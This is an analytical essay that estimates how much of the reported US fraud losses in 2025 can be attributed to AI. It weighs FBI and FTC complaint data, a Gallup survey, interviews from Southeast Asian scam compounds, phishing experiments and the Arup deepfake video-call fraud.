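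Total losses rose more because the average loss grew than because complaints increased. Between 2020 and 2025, complaints grew by 27%, from 791,790 to 1,008,597, while the average loss per complaint rose from about $5,300 to $20,699. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, sees the same pattern in its own database. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) attributes the growth largely to a sharp increase in people reporting losses of $100,000 or more.

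AI could help criminals take more from each victim, for example by keeping up a friendly conversation for weeks. But so could cryptocurrency, because it lets victims send their savings abroad in minutes and no bank can reverse the transfer. Complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion of the 2025 losses. The 2023 figure was $5.6 billion, 45% more than the year before, according to ABC News' *Americans lost $5.6 billion last year in cryptocurrency fraud scams* (2024), which implies about $3.9 billion in 2022. Losses involving cryptocurrency grew by about $7.5 billion between 2022 and 2025, or 70% of the rise in all reported losses.

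The 70% figure for cryptocurrency has the same weakness as any count of AI-involved harm, since some of these victims would have sent the money by bank transfer instead. The AI and cryptocurrency explanations also overlap. Between 74% and 83% of the losses the FBI labels as AI-related also involved cryptocurrency, depending on which FBI table one uses, so an assessor can't attribute 70% of the rise to cryptocurrency and then look for AI only in the remaining 30%.

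The FTC (2026) reported that losses to impostor scams nearly tripled between 2020 and 2025, to $3.5 billion, while losses to all fraud in its database rose more than fivefold. If fake voices and faces were behind the overall rise, impostor losses should have grown faster than other losses, so this is decent evidence against cloned voices as the main driver. It is weak evidence about AI-written messages in investment scams, which make up about half of the FTC's total. The FTC's database includes the FBI's complaints, so it isn't an independent check on the FBI's, but the two can still differ on a single crime. Losses to people posing as government officials rose by 17% in the FTC's figures for 2025, while in the FBI's figures they doubled among people aged 60 and over.

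### What the FBI's label covers

The FBI began labelling complaints as AI-related in 2025, so there are no earlier figures to compare. It applies the label when the information in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". The table shows how much of each kind of crime the label covers. In business e-mail compromise, a criminal poses as a boss, colleague or supplier and asks for a payment.

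| Crime | All losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share of losses | AI-related complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% | 4,356 |
| Business e-mail compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% | 135 |
| Fake technical support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% | 574 |
| Romance scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% | 626 |
| Fake jobs | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% | 691 |
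| Ransomware | $32 million | $0 | 0% | 16 |
| All complaints | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% | 22,364 |

As with cloned voices, victims can't mention AI they never noticed. A company hit by ransomware sees locked files and a demand for money, but not who or what wrote the program. Of 3,611 ransomware complaints, 16 (0.4%) mentioned AI. The MIT paper that its publisher later took down had attributed 80% of ransomware attacks to AI. Neither figure measures how many attacks used AI.

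Many victims of investment fraud probably don't realise how far AI was involved, but the FBI's figures don't show this. The FBI infers it from the gap between total investment losses of more than $8 billion and the $632 million labelled as involving AI. That gap would be just as wide if the other 93% of the money went to scammers who never used AI.

The label can also overcount. It covers a complaint about a fake trading platform that promised profits from "AI" software, even if a person typed every message and no AI existed. The FTC has brought cases against companies for similar false claims about how much money their AI would earn for customers. Investment fraud makes up 71% of all AI-related losses, but the FBI doesn't publish how many of those complaints involve scammers who used AI and how many involve scammers who only advertised it.

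The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. This doesn't show that AI doubles what a scammer takes, because investment scams, which cost victims far more than most other crimes, make up 19% of the AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. The average AI-related loss is 22% larger within investment fraud ($145,000 against $118,500) and 24% smaller within romance scams. Even the 22% difference may arise because the victims who lost the most looked hardest into what had happened to them, and so were more likely to report that AI was involved.

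### Asking the victims

Surveys reach people who never complained. For *United States of Scams* (2026), Gallup asked 5,173 American adults whether a scammer had tricked anyone in their household out of money in 2025. Of the 472 who described such a scam, 12% said it included AI or a deepfake, with a margin of error of about five points either way. In the FBI's data, only 2.2% of complaints mention AI. Part of the difference is probably that Gallup asked each person about AI, whereas people who complain to the FBI have to think of mentioning it. Gallup's respondents could still only report what they had noticed.

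The 12% is a share of scams, and the share of money lost could be quite different. The median loss was $500, but the most expensive scams cost victims tens of thousands of dollars, and those few cases determine the total. Gallup estimates that individuals lost $68 billion, with a 95% interval from $33 billion to $114 billion.

Only 13% of the scams in Gallup's survey reached the FTC or federal law enforcement. The rate was 3% for losses under $125 and 20% for losses of $2,000 or more, so federal figures overrepresent large losses. A separate poll described by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, found a rate of 15% for federal law enforcement alone. An older study cited by the FTC found that 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. The surveys define fraud differently, so the 4.8% and 13% rates don't establish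 a trend. But if reporting had risen by that much, complaints would have nearly tripled without any increase in fraud.

Other totals deserve more caution. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) states that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion". The $148 billion and the $6.3 billion are each about 7.1 times the corresponding FBI figure, which suggests that the group scaled up the FBI's figures to allow for unreported crime. If so, the $6.3 billion is already part of the $148 billion, just as the FBI's $893 million is part of its $20.9 billion. The word "added" also implies that AI caused these losses, when it was only mentioned in connection with them.

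The security company F-Secure reports in its *US Scam Intelligence & Impacts Report 2026* (2026) that losses tripled while people encountered scams about as often as before. F-Secure has a commercial interest because it sells scam protection, and the FTC's total rose by only about 25% in 2025. Gallup's funders also have an interest, since they include Meta, several banks and companies that sell fraud detection. But Gallup at least used a random sample and published its questions and error margins.

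### Inside the scam compounds

The criminals know better than their victims whether they use AI. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors forced to work there. The compounds specialise in what the researchers call romance baiting, in which an operator befriends or courts a stranger by text for weeks, then steers them to a fake cryptocurrency platform. This kind of investment fraud is the largest source of loss in the FBI's report, at $7.2 billion.

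The researchers began asking in detail about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed after that reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Operators used it to polish and translate messages and to draft replies from the victim's chat history. The AI-involved share of these scams may therefore be close to 100%, far above the 7% that the FBI's label gives for investment fraud.

It is much less clear how many extra victims the compounds found as a result. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did the messaging. The rest managed the operation, laundered the money and ran the last stage, in which a senior specialist persuades the victim to invest more and more. Insiders said that bosses considered this stage too important to leave to AI. If AI lets each operator handle twice as many conversations, the specialists have to handle twice as many victims, and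 they may not have time. The last stage would then limit how many people the compounds could defraud. The interviews don't show whether the specialists were already fully occupied.

Cheap labour also weakens the case that AI added much. Insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than paying for AI to run the conversations, and the researchers heard of no compound that had automated the whole courtship. Without ChatGPT, bosses who wanted more conversations could have brought in more captives. If they would have done so, AI adds little fraud and may even spare some people from forced labour, a harm that loss figures don't include. This may not hold for long, because AI keeps getting cheaper and police raids make it risky to keep many captives in one building.

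AI's clearest benefit to the compounds is translation. Operators could now write to victims in Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian without the slow work of finding captives fluent in each language. Because of AI, the compounds have probably defrauded people they would otherwise have left alone. This would hardly appear in American figures, since the compounds already worked in English. A better test would be whether losses in countries such as Italy or Brazil rose sharply after 2024 compared with those in English-speaking countries.

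Gressel and colleagues also ran a small trial. For a week, 22 volunteers chatted with two partners they believed to be human, though one was an AI agent built on models from 2024 and early 2025. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% and the human partners 18%, a ratio of about 2.5, but with so few people the gap amounts to about six volunteers. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and they recommended a puzzle game while the AI recommended a productivity app. The trial gives some evidence of how AI compares with a beginner, but very little of how it compares with an operator who has worked full-time for a year.

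### Phishing with and without AI

Trials of phishing, in which a fraudulent message tries to get the reader to click a link or hand over information, have compared AI with more skilled humans. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) found that 30% to 44% of people clicked on e-mails written by GPT, 69% to 79% clicked on e-mails that followed a method designed by a human expert, and 19% to 28% clicked on generic scam e-mails.

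A year later, AI-written e-mails drew as many clicks as those by human experts in one study. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, randomly divided 101 people into four groups and sent each a different kind of e-mail. The share who clicked was 12% for an ordinary scam e-mail, 54% for one by human experts, 54% for e-mails that an AI researched and wrote alone, and 56% when a person checked the AI's work.

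How much of the 54% click rate is attributable to AI depends on what the offender could do without it. For an offender who could otherwise send only ordinary scam e-mails, the risk ratio is 4.5, and 78% of the clicks are attributable to AI. For an expert, the ratio is 1 and AI adds no clicks. With about 25 people in each group, though, the result is consistent with a true difference of up to 28 points in either direction between the AI and the experts. The models also date from 2024, and today's would probably do better.

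AI might still add harm by making good e-mails cheap. Researching a target and writing to them by hand took the team about 34 minutes, while the AI did it for about four cents. The team estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable for large audiences. That estimate depends heavily on how the human works. The calculation charges the expert 30 minutes for every recipient, but in the experiment the experts wrote one e-mail and sent it to all 25 people in their group, which comes to 72 seconds each. On the paper's middle assumptions, 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment and each payment is worth $136. The expert would then make

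54.2% × 2.35% × $136 = $1.73 per e-mail, or about $86 an hour

before counting the value of their time. The AI would make about $100 an hour. Almost all of its advantage has gone.

Heiding and colleagues point out that a single e-mail about research jobs works on students at one university but would fail on a random list of 10,000 people. So AI's cost advantage should be large for mixed audiences and small for groups with something in common. The experiment stopped at the click, so the 2.35% is a guess borrowed from legitimate online marketing. If a person has to talk each victim into paying after the click, cheaper e-mails may only leave more victims waiting for that person.

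### A video call from the finance chief

The best-known deepfake payment fraud happened in early 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm. An employee received a message, supposedly from the company's finance chief in Britain, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with what looked and sounded like the finance chief and several colleagues, all of them fakes. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, or about $25.6 million.

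AI looks like a but-for cause of this payment, since the message alone had made the employee suspicious. But criminals were stealing similar sums by impersonating executives well before deepfakes. In January 2016, the Austrian aircraft-parts maker FACC disclosed a loss of about €50 million to criminals whose e-mails appeared to come from its chief executive. The fake video call also has a precedent. In 2015 and 2016, a gang took about €55 million from wealthy people by posing as France's defence minister, and on some calls one of its members wore a silicone mask of his face.

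A gang without AI could therefore have attempted the Arup fraud, though the mask trick needed a good actor, a dark room and only one face to copy. Deepfakes let far more gangs impersonate people on video, and can fill a meeting with familiar colleagues. How much they add across all such frauds depends on how often the fraud works without them. Suppose that an e-mail alone gets money from 2% of the finance clerks a gang approaches, and that following it with a fake video call raises this to 3%. The risk ratio is 1.5, so a third of the thefts with a fake call are attributable to AI. The other two thirds of the victims would have paid after the e-mail alone, although they would all remember the call as what convinced them.

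The Arup employee's early doubts make that case unusually clear, and they may have helped make it famous. An assessor who relied only on famous cases would overestimate AI's share.

Business e-mail compromise without AI is still a much larger problem in the FBI's figures than the kind that uses it. Of 24,768 complaints in 2025, 135 mentioned AI. Those 135 involved losses of $30 million, only a little more than Arup lost in one fraud, so a single case of that size could nearly double the AI total from one year to the next. Victims probably miss many cases where a chatbot wrote the e-mail, but a company that has paid out after a fake video call usually finds out that the call was fake. Calling the executive back on a number the company already has would stop both the e-mail and video versions.

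### Bounds on the AI part

The table applies the attributable-fraction formula to the $20.9 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI in 2025, using three values of the risk ratio (RR).

| Share of losses involving AI | Losses involving AI | Attributable if RR is 1.1 | Attributable if RR is 1.5 | Attributable if RR is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3%, from the FBI's label | $0.9 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.4 billion |
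| 12%, from Gallup's share of scams | $2.5 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 50%, assumed | $10.4 billion | $0.9 billion | $3.5 billion | $5.2 billion |

The estimate that half of all losses involved AI is a guess, though a reasonable one given the interviews. An assessor would get roughly that share if AI was involved in all the cryptocurrency investment fraud and in a fifth of the other losses.

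The phishing trial's ratio of 4.5 doesn't belong in the bottom row because it measures clicks and applies to offenders who could not write a good e-mail themselves. The bottom row consists mostly of compounds with trained staff and tested scripts, for which a ratio between 1.1 and 1.5 seems more likely. The ratio could also be 1, meaning that the compounds would have taken the same money without ChatGPT, and then none of that row would be attributable to it.

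The past trend gives a rough check on the larger figures. If AI accounted for $3.5 billion of losses in 2025, losses without it would have grown by about 19% a year since 2022, more slowly than in any year of the FBI's series since 2020. If it accounted for $5.2 billion, they would have grown by 15% a year. Growth may have slowed that much apart from AI, but anyone who puts AI's part above $5 billion needs to explain why the growth in cryptocurrency fraud would have faded without it.

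Counting unreported fraud would raise all of these figures. Using Gallup's figures of $68 billion and 12%, and a ratio of 1.5, AI's part comes to $2.7 billion. Subtracting the fraud that banks prevented with their own AI would lower the net effect, but none of these sources measures it.

The FBI says Operation Level Up, in which agents contact people in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment scam, has cut potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024. Assuming the lowest share in the table and a ratio of 1.5, removing AI from every reported fraud in 2025 would have saved about $300 million. The FBI's figure is also counterfactual, because agents have to estimate how much more each person would have sent if nobody had contacted them.
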